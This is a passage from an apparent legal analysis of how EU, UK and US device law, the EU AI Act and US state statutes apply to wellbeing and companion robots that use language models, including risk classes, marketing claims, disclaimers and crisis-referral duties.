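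One could argue for a higher class, because depression can lead to suicide and Rule 11 puts software in Class III if decisions based on it may cause death. Read literally, the rule would cover almost any software for depression. The group avoids this result by asking what is reasonably likely to follow from incorrect information. That seems sensible for a questionnaire but is less convincing for an unsupervised robot with a language model, because the models tested by Shah, Gupta and colleagues often failed to name the danger in a message about suicide or violence.

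The Class III example comes from Rule 22, which covers therapeutic devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device manages the patient. The rule's own examples are closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators. Rule 22 could be a serious obstacle for adaptive robots. VITA's estimates of a person's mood were not a diagnosis, but a similar robot sold for depression would closely match the group's example if it gave its user a depression questionnaire each week and chose the next exercises from the score.

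Class III seems excessive for a robot that chooses between two worksheets, but the rule gives makers a reason to choose a safer design. If the robot sent the score to a therapist and the therapist chose the exercises, the maker would have a good case for Class IIa. The FDA's advisers also wanted a professional to stay involved, so a maker could plan one supervised product for both markets. NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, reports that a revision of the EU's general classification guidance updated the text on Rules 10 and 22, but describes the revision as mainly clarification.

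### The proposed reform

The EU rules could change, because the European Commission (2025) proposed a reform of the Regulation in December 2025. The Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe, about 90% of them small or medium-sized. An outside review is a heavier burden for these smaller companies than for large ones.

A proposal doesn't change anyone's duties until the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. Rule 11 matters most to robot makers, because a small change in its wording could move a talking robot between Class I and Class IIa. Guidance from the MHRA, the British regulator, dated July 29, 2026, still gives the rule's original wording. But the EU has amended other parts of the Regulation several times, and the latest consolidated version dates from July 19, 2026, so makers should work from that text rather than the 2017 original.

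### The link to the AI Act

The line between Class I and Class IIa also matters under the EU's AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on high-risk AI systems. As Ebers explains, a medical device that uses AI is high-risk if the Medical Device Regulation requires a third party to assess it, which generally means Class IIa or above. The maker must then meet requirements on risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The notified body checks these requirements and the device rules in a single assessment.

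So a robot that treats depression by conversation would probably be high-risk. Paro uses AI too, but it would not be high-risk on this ground because it is in Class I. A gratitude coach would not be either, because it isn't a medical device, although other parts of the Act can still apply to it.

A Class IIa robot is a medium-risk device under the Medical Device Regulation but a high-risk AI system under the AI Act. Ebers notes that the Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible, while the AI Act refers to an appropriate balance, and that neither law has a general rule about which prevails. A maker could end up writing two risk analyses for the same robot.

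The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would have applied these high-risk requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028 at the latest. The EU changed the timetable in 2026, so makers should take the date from the amended Act rather than from older guides.

Ebers's main criticism is that many care robots fall outside both laws. A robot that chats every day with older people in a care home has no medical purpose if its maker sells it as a companion. The Medical Device Regulation then does not cover it, so it cannot qualify as high-risk by this route. Ebers wants basic rules and an external audit for all robots and AI used in healthcare, at least to verify their makers' claims.

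Ebers calls these systems "unregulated" but accepts in a footnote that the AI Act's transparency duties arguably apply to them, so the word is a little strong. But the criticism is right about clinical evidence. A care home might have both a Paro, whose maker has to evaluate clinical data, and a far more talkative companion robot whose maker doesn't, even though the second has many more ways to upset a resident with dementia.

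### The UK's two-part test

The UK has two sets of device rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation. Great Britain uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the older EU directives, and currently also accepts devices with EU certification. Great Britain's definition of a medical device leaves out prediction and prognosis but includes the purposes most relevant to a wellbeing robot, such as preventing, treating or alleviating disease.

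The UK also has detailed official guidance on mental health software, which the EU lacks. The MHRA published *Digital Mental Health Technology* in February 2025 and last revised it in July 2026, when it reworded a single example. Under this guidance, a product is likely to be a medical device if it has a medical purpose and its software does enough, or has sufficient "functionality".

A product has a medical purpose if it performs a clinical task and is aimed at clinical conditions or symptoms. Tracking is a clinical task, so software that tracks anxiety levels has a medical purpose, but software that tracks an athlete's mental performance does not, because it isn't aimed at a clinical condition or symptom. The MHRA's list of clinical tasks includes digital CBT, an "AI therapist", and teaching people knowledge and skills.

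Its sample statements about sleep show how much a few words can matter:

| Statement of purpose | Medical purpose? |
|---|---|
| Supports treatment of poor sleep, only for wellbeing and at levels too mild for a diagnosis | No |
| Supports treatment of poor sleep, which may be part of a condition such as insomnia disorder | Yes |
| Improves sleep and can prevent common conditions such as depression and anxiety | Yes |

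The UK is stricter than the US about claims that a product reduces the risk of a disease. The FDA's wellness policy allows some of these claims, but the MHRA treats a suggestion that a product reduces the risk of depression as a sign of a medical purpose. A company selling the same robot in both countries would need different wording on the packaging.

The type of user matters too. The MHRA treats a product that "reduces stress for those with epilepsy" as medical, even if the stress is mild, because the product is for people with a diagnosed condition. By the same logic, a robot sold to reduce stress in people with dementia has a medical purpose in the UK. This closes part of the gap that Ebers describes, though a robot sold only for companionship would probably still not count as a medical device.

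The MHRA also looks beyond the official statement. In one of its examples, a website presents a product as support for wellbeing, but the maker's social media suggests that it lowers the risk of depression, or healthcare professionals regularly recommend it to people with moderate depression. The maker can then either treat the product as a medical device or remove the suggestions and make sure that nobody recommends or uses it for medical purposes. The second option would be hard for a robot maker, which may not know what family doctors tell their patients.

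Screening can also be evidence of a product's purpose. The MHRA sees a medical purpose in a product that includes a standard questionnaire, such as the PHQ-9 for depression, and lets people keep using it whatever they score. Turning people away because of their scores, as the Cambridge team did, would support a claim that the robot is only for wellbeing. A maker could also avoid the problem by not screening anyone, but the MHRA should discourage this because the maker would not know which users are ill.

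### Scripts, chatbots and functionality

Software counts as low functionality if it only stores information, passes it on unchanged, shows fixed content or does sums that a user can easily check. It counts as high functionality if it gives interactive or personalised output, does complex calculations or uses AI in any way to process information.

Several of the MHRA's 29 examples are close to a conversational coach. In one, the user picks from ten fixed modules and writes in digital worksheets, which the MHRA classes as low functionality. If the user can also write a distressing thought on a leaf and watch it float down a river, the MHRA classes the functionality as high because the content is now interactive. The closest example is an "AI coach / companion / therapist" that replies compassionately to text messages and may give personalised advice, which is also high functionality. A generative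 AI chatbot that only collects a new user's details in a welcoming way is classed as high too.

An AI companion with no medical purpose is not a medical device, however high its functionality. But a maker who gives a robot a language model can no longer argue that its functionality is too low for it to count as a device, so whether it is one depends on its purpose.

A safety feature could make a wellbeing robot seem to qualify as a medical device. The MHRA counts predicting the risk of a crisis as a medical purpose, and one of its examples of high functionality is an algorithm that looks for high-risk posts in a support forum. A gratitude robot that listened for suicidal remarks might seem to meet both conditions. The better reading is that a safety feature doesn't change what the robot is for. As with the FDA's wellness policy, an official example would reassure makers.

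### Applying software guidance to a robot

None of the 29 examples is a robot. The guidance mentions phones, computers, wearables, virtual reality headsets and brain stimulation headsets. But its landing page, the MHRA's *Digital mental health technology*, defines such technology as software "and related hardware", and the section on hardware gives a good idea of how the MHRA might treat a robot.

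If medical software runs on any ordinary phone or laptop, the maker can treat the software alone as the medical device. If it needs specific hardware that the maker sells for that purpose, the two may be parts of one medical device, accessories to each other, or a system. A therapy program written for Blossom and sold with it would fit that description, so the maker would also have to assess the robot's crocheted body. Whichever arrangement the maker chooses, the MHRA expects evidence that the software and hardware are safe and work together. For a robot, that should include evidence on speech recognition, because a robot can mishear users, whereas the MHRA's AI coach reads typed messages.

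The functionality test is also less likely to exempt a robot than an app. One example is the scripted Pepper, sold with the claim that it "reduces symptoms in adults with mild depression". An app containing only its 150 fixed lines might count as a digital book and escape regulation, but Pepper's mood-estimation software counts as high functionality. The legal definition also covers instruments and sets no minimum level of functionality for them, so a machine sold to treat depression could be a medical device even if its software alone was not.

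### Classes in Great Britain

For a device that qualifies, the rules in Great Britain are much more lenient than the EU's. They have no equivalent of Rule 11. Software falls in Class IIa if, for example, it allows direct diagnosis, and in Class I if no other rule applies. As the MHRA's *Digital mental health technologies guidance launched to help manufacturers and safeguard users* explains, makers certify Class I devices themselves, while anything higher needs an approved body or a notified body. (An approved body is the UK's version of a notified body.)

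The likely results for a robot, which are inferences from the rules and guidance and not official decisions, are:

| What the robot is sold to do | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Lead gratitude exercises for healthy staff | Not a device | Not a device |
| Comfort people with dementia through touch, like Paro | Class I | Class I |
| Lead CBT for depression, with a specialist deciding on the treatment | Class IIa | Class I |
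| Treat depression with no specialist involved | Class IIb | Class I |
| Judge from conversation whether someone is depressed | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Make that judgement and adapt its own treatment to match | Class III | Class IIa |

The fourth row is the most troubling. A robot that treated depression unsupervised could go on sale in Great Britain once its maker declared that it met the rules, while one that only assessed people would need outside review. Bad treatment can do at least as much harm as a bad assessment, so the MHRA should correct this as it develops the classification of software under a new UK framework. In the meantime, a maker who wants to sell across the UK also has to meet the EU rules that apply in Northern Ireland.

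Limbic Access, a British chatbot, is an example of what qualifies for a higher class. Health Tech World's *Mental health chatbot gains medical device status in world first* (2023) reports that it was the first AI mental health chatbot to obtain Class IIa certification in the UK. People can use it to refer themselves for talking therapy from the NHS, the public health service. It gathers information about their symptoms and predicts which of eight common disorders they have, and a clinician then does the full assessment. By January 2023, about 130,000 patients had used it, and a quarter of the NHS's talking therapy services were working with it.

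The class makes sense because Limbic Access helps with diagnosis. It closely resembles an MHRA example in which software estimates the probability of mental health conditions and professionals rely on the result to sort patients. Health Tech World says that the certificate "establishes" the chatbot's clinical effectiveness, but the certificate concerns assessment and doesn't show that a chatbot can treat anyone. If the reported accuracy of 93% held for all 130,000 patients, the chatbot would have misclassified about 9,100 of them, leaving clinicians to catch the errors.

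A home robot would have no clinician to catch those errors. It could also fall into Class IIa while doing much less than Limbic's software does, because the MHRA warns that even an indicative diagnosis may be enough when members of the public use a device themselves. If a maker advertised that its companion robot could tell owners when they seemed depressed, the robot would probably need an approved body's certificate before it went on sale.

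## Can a maker avoid device rules by calling the robot a coach?

A maker could try to avoid that certificate by deleting the claim about depression and calling the robot a coach. This will often work if the robot's advertising, instructions and functions all fit the new description. It will probably fail if the robot still gives its owner a depression score, or if the company still promises relief from anxiety on social media. European courts give makers more freedom to define a product's purpose than the FDA does, although the EU's top court emphasised an objective test in July 2026.

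### Why the maker's words matter

A regulator can't judge whether a robot works without knowing what it is supposed to do. The maker's claim also affects who buys the robot and how much they rely on it. Someone who buys a robot that "treats anxiety" may be more likely to put off seeing a doctor than someone who buys one for company. If the maker defines the purpose, it can also work out its legal duties before selling the robot.

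The drawback is that a company can escape regulation through how it describes its product. Ebers reports that more and more makers label their products non-medical for this reason, sometimes with a disclaimer against medical use.

### What the EU's top court decided

The leading case on such disclaimers concerned ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012), the system's Dutch maker, BioSemi, marketed it for research and stated that it was "not designed or intended to be used for diagnosis or treatment of disease". Brain Products, a competitor that had certified a similar product as a medical device, argued that ActiveTwo needed certification too because someone could use it for diagnosis.

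The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed in *Brain Products v BioSemi* (C-219/11). It held that, under the law at the time, a product for investigating a "physiological process" was a medical device only if its maker intended it for a medical purpose. ActiveTwo was plainly made to investigate such a process, but researchers used it on healthy volunteers. The Court pointed out that the law was about *medical* devices and consistently referred to patients.

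The Court did not say what would happen if a maker's description was a pretence. William Fry's *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices* reports that the Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had proposed that a product whose nature makes it solely for medical use is a device, whatever its maker calls it. The judges didn't take up the point. Covington notes that it is also unclear what happens when a company labels a product as non-medical but sells it to a hospital for a medical purpose.

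Five years later, the Court applied the same principle to software in *Snitem* (C-329/16), where a French trade association and Philips France had challenged a national certification rule for programs that help doctors prescribe drugs. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* held that the maker must intend the software for a specifically medical purpose, and that use in a medical setting is not enough. A program that checks a patient's data for dangerous drug interactions meets that test, but one that only stores or transmits records does not.

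*Snitem* is also relevant to robots because the judges said that software can be a medical device without acting directly on the body, so therapy by conversation can count. They also looked at each function separately, so only the modules of a program that meet the definition need certification. A company could therefore sell a companion robot with a certified anxiety module without having to certify the functions that tell jokes or report the weather.

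### Limits on disclaimers

The ActiveTwo case then returned to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), which ruled for BioSemi in April 2013. Under that ruling, *Messgerät II*, a maker can exclude medical use if it does so clearly and does not act arbitrarily.

The disclaimer was clear because the intended buyers were scientists who understood electrophysiology. The stated purpose was neither contradictory nor scientifically untenable, so the disclaimer was not arbitrary. ActiveTwo also couldn't diagnose anyone unless the buyer installed a conversion program and added diagnostic software from other companies.

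The maker of a home robot would have a weaker case on both points. Its buyers are members of the public, and the FDA noted in its 2025 briefing that many people may not know the difference between wellness apps and medical devices for mental health. A robot with a language model can also lead someone through a CBT exercise without being converted first. If an advert showed the robot calming a person during a panic attack, a small-print disclaimer would be hard to defend.

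The CJEU returned to the subject on July 2, 2026, in *Diagramm Halbach* (C-427/24), a case about blank wristbands for identifying hospital patients. The manufacturer's promotional material discussed medication errors and patient safety, but described the wristbands only as a way to identify people. Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026) explains that a product is a medical device only if the maker's statements about its use indicate a medical purpose and the product is objectively capable of serving one. The wristbands met neither condition.

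According to Sidley's *Is my product a medical device*, the ruling makes a statement decisive only if it relates to the product's actual use. A robot advert that merely quoted statistics about anxiety might therefore count as background, but one that said the robot helps with anxiety would not.

Heuking's *Patient Wristbands as Medical Devices or Mere Identification Tools* (2026) argues that the second condition also stops makers from avoiding the rules by not stating a medical purpose. That seems to go further than the ruling. If a product must meet both conditions, a robot that can deliver therapy but has no stated medical purpose meets only one.

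Heuking's reading is more convincing when the maker's instructions show the robot's purpose. For example, a manual might tell the owner to describe a panic attack, rate the fear and test it against the evidence. The manual would still describe that use if the maker removed the word "therapy" from the box. But if the maker has written nothing like this, EU law has no clear way to deal with avoidance of the device rules.

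### The American rule

In the US, the maker's words are only one kind of evidence of a product's intended use, alongside its design and how it is sold. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) lists other evidence that may count, including internal company documents, consumer intent and a product's "well-known uses and abuses".

Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a company's knowledge of how people use its product can also count as evidence of intended use, even if the company never advertises that use. But if the FDA has authorised a device or exempted it from premarket notification, the agency will not conclude that the maker intends a new use solely because the maker knows that health professionals use the device that way. Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022)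 notes that the agency can still weigh this knowledge alongside other evidence. The exception for authorised and exempted devices doesn't cover consumers' use of a product that has never been through device regulation, so the maker of an ordinary companion robot could not rely on it.

The FDA used several of these kinds of evidence against the fitness band maker WHOOP. WHOOP had added Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure, and maintained that it was for wellness. In its *Warning Letter* (2025) of July 14, the FDA called the feature an unauthorised medical device.

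The FDA based its decision mainly on what the feature measured. It considered a blood pressure estimate "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so describing it as a wellness feature could not change its purpose. The FDA had cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even when their labels didn't mention those conditions. It also pointed to WHOOP's use of the phrase "medical-grade" and to a gauge that marked a target range in green, yellow and orange. WHOOP's disclaimers did not change the FDA's conclusion, and the agency said people were already using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

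WHOOP refused to disable its blood pressure feature after an FDA warning, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Lawyers Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger called the FDA's approach aggressive in *Blood Pressure Rising* (2025). Mondaq's *FDA Warning Letter Reminds Industry That Wellness Claims Only Go So Far* suggested that companies might argue the First Amendment protects truthful wellness claims.

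The FDA's revised wellness policy of January 2026 then covered some blood pressure estimates. On June 17, the agency told WHOOP in its *Closeout Letter* (2026) that it did not intend to enforce device rules against a modified version of the feature with changed labelling. The letter covers only that version and doesn't say that the feature is not a device. The warning letter is therefore still a useful guide to how the FDA infers a maker's intent, but a less reliable one to what the agency will enforce.

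### One robot, five claims

Suppose a company sells a small tabletop robot that runs on a language model. It asks its owner about their week, discusses whatever comes up and suggests breathing exercises. It doesn't score or diagnose anything. The company never changes the robot, only the main claim on the box. These are the likely answers, with the degree of certainty in brackets:

| Claim | US | EU | UK |
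|---|---|---|---|
| "Reflect on your week" | Not a device (high) | Not a device (high) | Not a device (high) |
| "Feel less stressed" | Free of device rules in practice (fairly high) | Not a device (fairly high) | Not a device if limited to everyday stress (moderate) |
| "Live well with anxiety" | Probably a device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules (low) | Probably a device (moderate) | Device (fairly high) |
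| "Reduce anxiety symptoms" | Device that needs FDA review (fairly high) | Device (high) | Device (high) |
| "Treats generalised anxiety disorder" | Device that needs FDA review (very high) | Device (very high) | Device (very high) |

People can reflect on their week with a diary. The first claim mentions no disease or symptom, so it gives the robot no medical purpose in any of the three systems.

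The American wellness policy expressly allows claims about managing stress, which is not in itself a disease. The main doubt in the US is whether the FDA would regard open-ended conversation as low risk. In the UK, the answer depends on the rest of the packaging, because the MHRA treats even a common symptom such as worrying as clinical if the product also seems to be for people with a diagnosable disorder. The company would be safer if it said the robot is only for everyday stress and kept its adverts consistent with that.

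The three systems are most likely to differ on the claim "Live well with anxiety." "Anxiety" can mean nerves before an exam or a disorder that lasts for years. In the UK, this ambiguity counts against the company because the claim could include people with a diagnosis. An EU authority would consider how buyers understand the words. It would probably conclude that the robot is meant to alleviate a disease, because "live with" suggests a lasting condition, although the company could reply that it promises only general support.

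The FDA accepts the phrase "may help living well with anxiety" when it is tied to a healthy lifestyle, but the slogan on the box leaves out both "may help" and the lifestyle. The company could easily correct the wording, but it would find it harder to show that the robot encourages a lifestyle choice with a generally accepted link to anxiety. Breathing exercises might meet that standard. Conversation with a robot probably would not, because the trials have been small.

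In the fourth claim, the company promises to relieve symptoms, which is a medical purpose under all three definitions. The company could argue that healthy people feel anxious too, but the word "symptoms" makes that argument weak. The fifth claim is almost indisputably medical. If the company added "not a medical device" underneath, the disclaimer would contradict the claim, and the German court's test does not protect a contradictory purpose.

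The robot's risk class is less certain than its status as a device. With the fifth claim, it would probably be at least Class IIa in the EU but Class I in Great Britain. The company could certify a Class I robot itself, so it would gain less in Great Britain by calling the robot a coach.

The robot is no safer with the first claim than with the fifth, because a robot that fails to recognise a suicidal remark will do so however it is marketed.

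### One claim, new functions

Now suppose the wording on the box stays "feel less stressed" while the company adds functions through software updates. The first update lets owners rate their stress from one to ten and look back at old ratings. This probably doesn't change the robot's regulatory status, because software that only stores information is not a medical device under either *Snitem* or the MHRA's guidance.

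The robot's next update lets it estimate the owner's mood from their voice. If the robot says "you sound tense today", it is probably still a wellness product, because healthy people are tense at times. The FDA could not easily argue that tension is as closely tied to a disease as blood pressure is. If the robot instead reports an "anxiety level" and tracks it over time, the MHRA would probably consider its purpose medical.

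A third update adds the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire that the Cambridge team used for screening. It has nine questions, each worth up to three points, and a total of 10 to 14 means moderate depression. The total means little apart from depression, so the FDA could reason as it did about WHOOP's blood pressure estimates. In the EU, the results screen would be a statement from the maker that the robot assesses depression. In either place, the stress claim on the box would do little to keep the robot from being regulated as a medical device.

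The UK result is less clear. The MHRA classes a PHQ-9 as low functionality if users can easily check the result, so the questionnaire alone might not be a medical device. To rely on this, the company needs user studies showing that typical users can spot a wrong score without a calculator. A robot that reads the questions aloud and announces only a total would probably fail this test. A plain graph of past scores can also count as low functionality, but a graph that marks scores well above the user's average with a red flag does not.

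Adding a nine-question questionnaire, even one that is easy to check, could turn the robot's ordinary conversation into a medical device. Unless the company turned away people with high scores, that conversation would probably gain a medical purpose too, and it already has high functionality because it uses AI.

### A companion that users treat as a therapist

The hardest case is a companion robot sold with no health claim. Suppose the company sells the same tabletop robot, without the questionnaire, as "someone to talk to". One owner has panic attacks and tells the robot about them every night. The robot's language model learned CBT techniques from its training text, so it helps her question her fears and plan for the next attack. Nobody at the company wrote those exercises or suggested that she use the robot this way.

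In the EU, this robot would probably not be a medical device. It may have some therapeutic effect, but its maker has given it no medical purpose. The Advocate General's proposed exception would not cover it, since that was for products with only a medical use. The German limit on arbitrary disclaimers is unlikely to apply either, because someone could plausibly buy a robot for companionship.

The MHRA pays more attention to what users do. It advises makers to monitor how people use a product and check whether that matches its stated purpose, so the robot's status could change if NHS therapists began recommending it for panic attacks. The guidance is less helpful when people use a robot as a therapist without any professional knowing. It doesn't specify how common such use must be before the robot's purpose changes.

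The FDA has the clearest legal basis for acting, because a maker's knowledge of an unadvertised use can help show that the maker intended that use. But in the WHOOP case, users' behaviour only supported a conclusion the FDA had already drawn from the feature itself. For a general companion robot, the FDA would have to rely on users' behaviour much more. Its case would be stronger if the company had trained the model on therapy sessions or described anxious people as a target market in internal documents. Separately, a shop that advertised the robot as a treatment for panic attacks would have to supply suitable labelling for that use, as any seller must when it intends a new use.

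Intended-purpose tests can miss robots like this because they work best for products with a few functions chosen by the maker. With a language model, the user can change the purpose mid-conversation. In the messages Shah and Mukhanov analysed, students steered their wellbeing coach this way. A robot can tell jokes at dinner and act as a therapist at midnight, and "someone to talk to" accurately describes both uses. Regulators will rarely see the private conversations that show its use has changed.

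It would make little sense to count every actual use, because diaries, search engines and general chatbots would then be regulated as medical devices just because some of the people who confide in them are ill. But the American rule gives weight to what a company knows, which discourages companies from studying whether vulnerable people rely on their robots. The FDA could use the findings against them, whereas a company that never checks can say that it didn't know.

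## What rules apply when the robot is not a medical device?

A companion robot that falls outside device law must still comply with general privacy and product liability law, and with laws specific to AI. Some US states ban companies from offering AI as therapy. Others require companion chatbots to respond when a user mentions suicide. In the EU, the AI Act regulates disclosure, manipulation and emotion recognition. Legislators mostly had apps in mind, but much of the wording also covers a talking robot.

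### Therapy without a licence

The American bans largely rely on states' power to license mental health professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Whether they apply therefore depends on who provides the therapy, regardless of how well it works.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, passed in 2025, prohibits any person or company from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The act mentions therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence" only as an example, so the ban would also cover a robot that ran its language model offline. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the harm caused.

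The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. "Improve" goes well beyond the medical purposes in device law. Pepper's gratitude exercises are supposed to improve people's mental health, so on a literal reading only a licensed professional could lead them. The act exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, which probably protects a robot that leads scripted gratitude exercises. It is less clear whether "materials" includes a robot that composes its replies during the conversation.

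Licensed professionals in Illinois may use AI for tasks such as billing and keeping notes, but they may not let it detect emotions or communicate therapeutically with clients, which includes offering empathy to someone in distress. A therapist there could not give a patient the Blossom robot for CBT homework between sessions, even under supervision, although the FDA's advisers wanted a professional involved in this kind of treatment.

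The Illinois General Assembly also made no exception for devices that the FDA has authorised. A company could prove in a randomised trial that its robot relieves depression, get it authorised, and still face a penalty in Illinois, unless a court decided that federal law took precedence. This is a serious flaw, because the law treats the best-tested products the same as untested ones.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) has been in force since July 2025 and applies to anyone who provides or operates an AI system. A company may not state or imply that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or that any "avatar or embodiment" of the system is a therapist, counsellor or doctor. The word "embodiment" comes close to naming robots. A company also may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do something that would count as professional care if a person did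 it. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation.

Nevada's definition of professional care includes preventing mental illness, so a coach that promises to prevent depression would risk falling under the state's law as well as EU device law. But the words "specifically programmed" probably exclude the companion robot whose owner tells it about her panic attacks, because nobody designed it for that. Blossom would be much harder to defend because its builders told the language model it was a therapist. Nevada also allows advertising for self-help products that don't claim to offer professional care.

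The law also bars therapists from using AI directly with patients, and bars public schools from using it to do a school counsellor's mental health work. A school could probably still buy a robot that leads breathing exercises.

Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. The Therabot trial gives this argument some support, and Nevada's law, like Illinois's, has no exception for products that the FDA has authorised. The argument is weaker for the robots that companies can sell today, because none of them has evidence comparable to Therabot's.

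### Utah's alternative to a ban

Utah allows AI to do therapy-like work but regulates how companies offer it. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025), enacted through HB 452, applies to suppliers of a "mental health chatbot". A product counts as one only if it uses generative AI to hold conversations like those between a patient and a licensed therapist, and if its supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help with a mental health condition.

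The definition includes systems that communicate by audio, so a speaking robot can qualify. It excludes systems that provide only scripted output, "such as guided meditations or mindfulness exercises", so Pepper, with its 150 scripted lines, would be exempt. A robot like Blossom would be covered if its maker sold it for anxiety.

The chatbot must disclose that it is an AI before anyone first uses it, whenever a user returns after more than seven days, and whenever someone asks. If it recommends a product in return for payment, it must label the advertisement and disclose the business relationship. The supplier may not choose advertisements based on what users tell the chatbot, so if someone told their robot about their insomnia, the supplier could not use that to advertise a mattress to them. Fines are up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can order the supplier to give up money it made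 by breaking the law.

For a robot sold in all three states, the likely results are as follows. They are inferences from the wording, not official decisions.

| Robot | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads scripted gratitude exercises | Probably allowed as self-help | Allowed | Outside the chatbot law |
| Uses a language model to help people "feel less stressed" | Uncertain | Probably allowed | Probably outside the chatbot law |
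| Uses a language model to treat an anxiety disorder | Banned | Banned | Allowed by the chatbot law, with disclosure and limits on advertising |
| Keeps people company, but an owner uses it as a therapist | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Covered only if a reasonable person would expect it to help with a mental health condition |

The third robot would also be a medical device, so Utah's permission would not free its maker from the FDA's rules.

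### More states, and a veto in California

Other states acted in 2026, though sources differ on how many now ban AI therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. *State laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) counts six states with laws on AI therapy or mental health chatbots, including Utah, which has no ban, but not Colorado or Maine. Moen counted only laws whose text was available from an official source, which may explain the omissions.

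State bans also differ in scope. Maine's law prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI, in terms much like those of Illinois's law. The governor signed it on April 13, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). Tennessee's law, in force since July 1, is narrower. Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health* describes it as a ban on AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation and a right for individuals to sue. A robot in Tennessee could apparently lead someone through CBT as long as it didn't pose as a therapist.

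California nearly joined the stricter group. Ibarra's *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026) reports that Senator Steve Padilla wrote SB 903 to let AI support clinicians but not practise psychotherapy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

### Companion chatbots and the crisis rule

California regulates AI companions whether or not they are called therapists. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. Most talking companion robots would fit this definition, but Paro would not because it doesn't use language.

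The law exempts a stand-alone device that works as a speaker and voice assistant, but only if the device doesn't sustain a relationship or produce outputs "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". A smart speaker that sets timers would qualify, but a robot that promises to love its owner unconditionally clearly would not. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that the law's exemptions may depend on subjective judgements, such as when repeated interactions become a sustained relationship.

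The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. This will rarely matter for a robot that looks like one. A much more important rule is that the operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which includes referring people to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. The operator must publish the details of this protocol online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

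Because of this rule, a maker worried about the FDA's limits on clinical prompts can't simply have its robot change the subject after a suicidal remark in California. The robot would have to make the referral, even though the FDA might not accept it.

New York has a similar crisis rule but a narrower definition. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human or human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The provider must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal remarks and refer the user to a crisis service. It must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least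 every three hours in a long one. The notice can be spoken, which suits a robot without a screen. The state can seek up to $15,000 for each day of violation.

The New York definition could exclude some robots for odd reasons. Blossom would probably fall outside the law because it stored nothing between sessions, even though it talked to students about their distress. A talking robot dog might fall outside because its relationship with its owner resembles a pet's. California's law is a better model on the type of relationship, because a user's social needs matter more than whether the robot imitates a person or an animal.

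New York's companion law also exempts systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes or employee productivity, which might include a coach like VITA in an office. If so, the law wouldn't require any response when an employee mentions suicide to the robot.

### Children's robots

In 2026, both states added much stricter rules for people under 18. California's *Adam's Law* (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026) replaces SB 243's provisions for minors, and most of the new duties start on July 1, 2027. Before offering a new companion chatbot, an operator will have to assess its risks to children and reduce them. By default, a child may use the chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours per day, and the chatbot may not use old conversations in new ones. Parents can change these settings.

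Operators must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. That would be difficult with a robot sold mainly for comfort. A maker that doesn't ask users' ages must apply most of the child protections to everyone.

Under the California law, if a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, a chatbot's operator must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, when this is safe, or provide a direct connection to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that operators will have to alert parents, but the law lets them provide the crisis line connection instead. A robot could therefore connect a teenager to a crisis line without revealing the conversation to a parent, which might matter if the teenager is afraid of their family.

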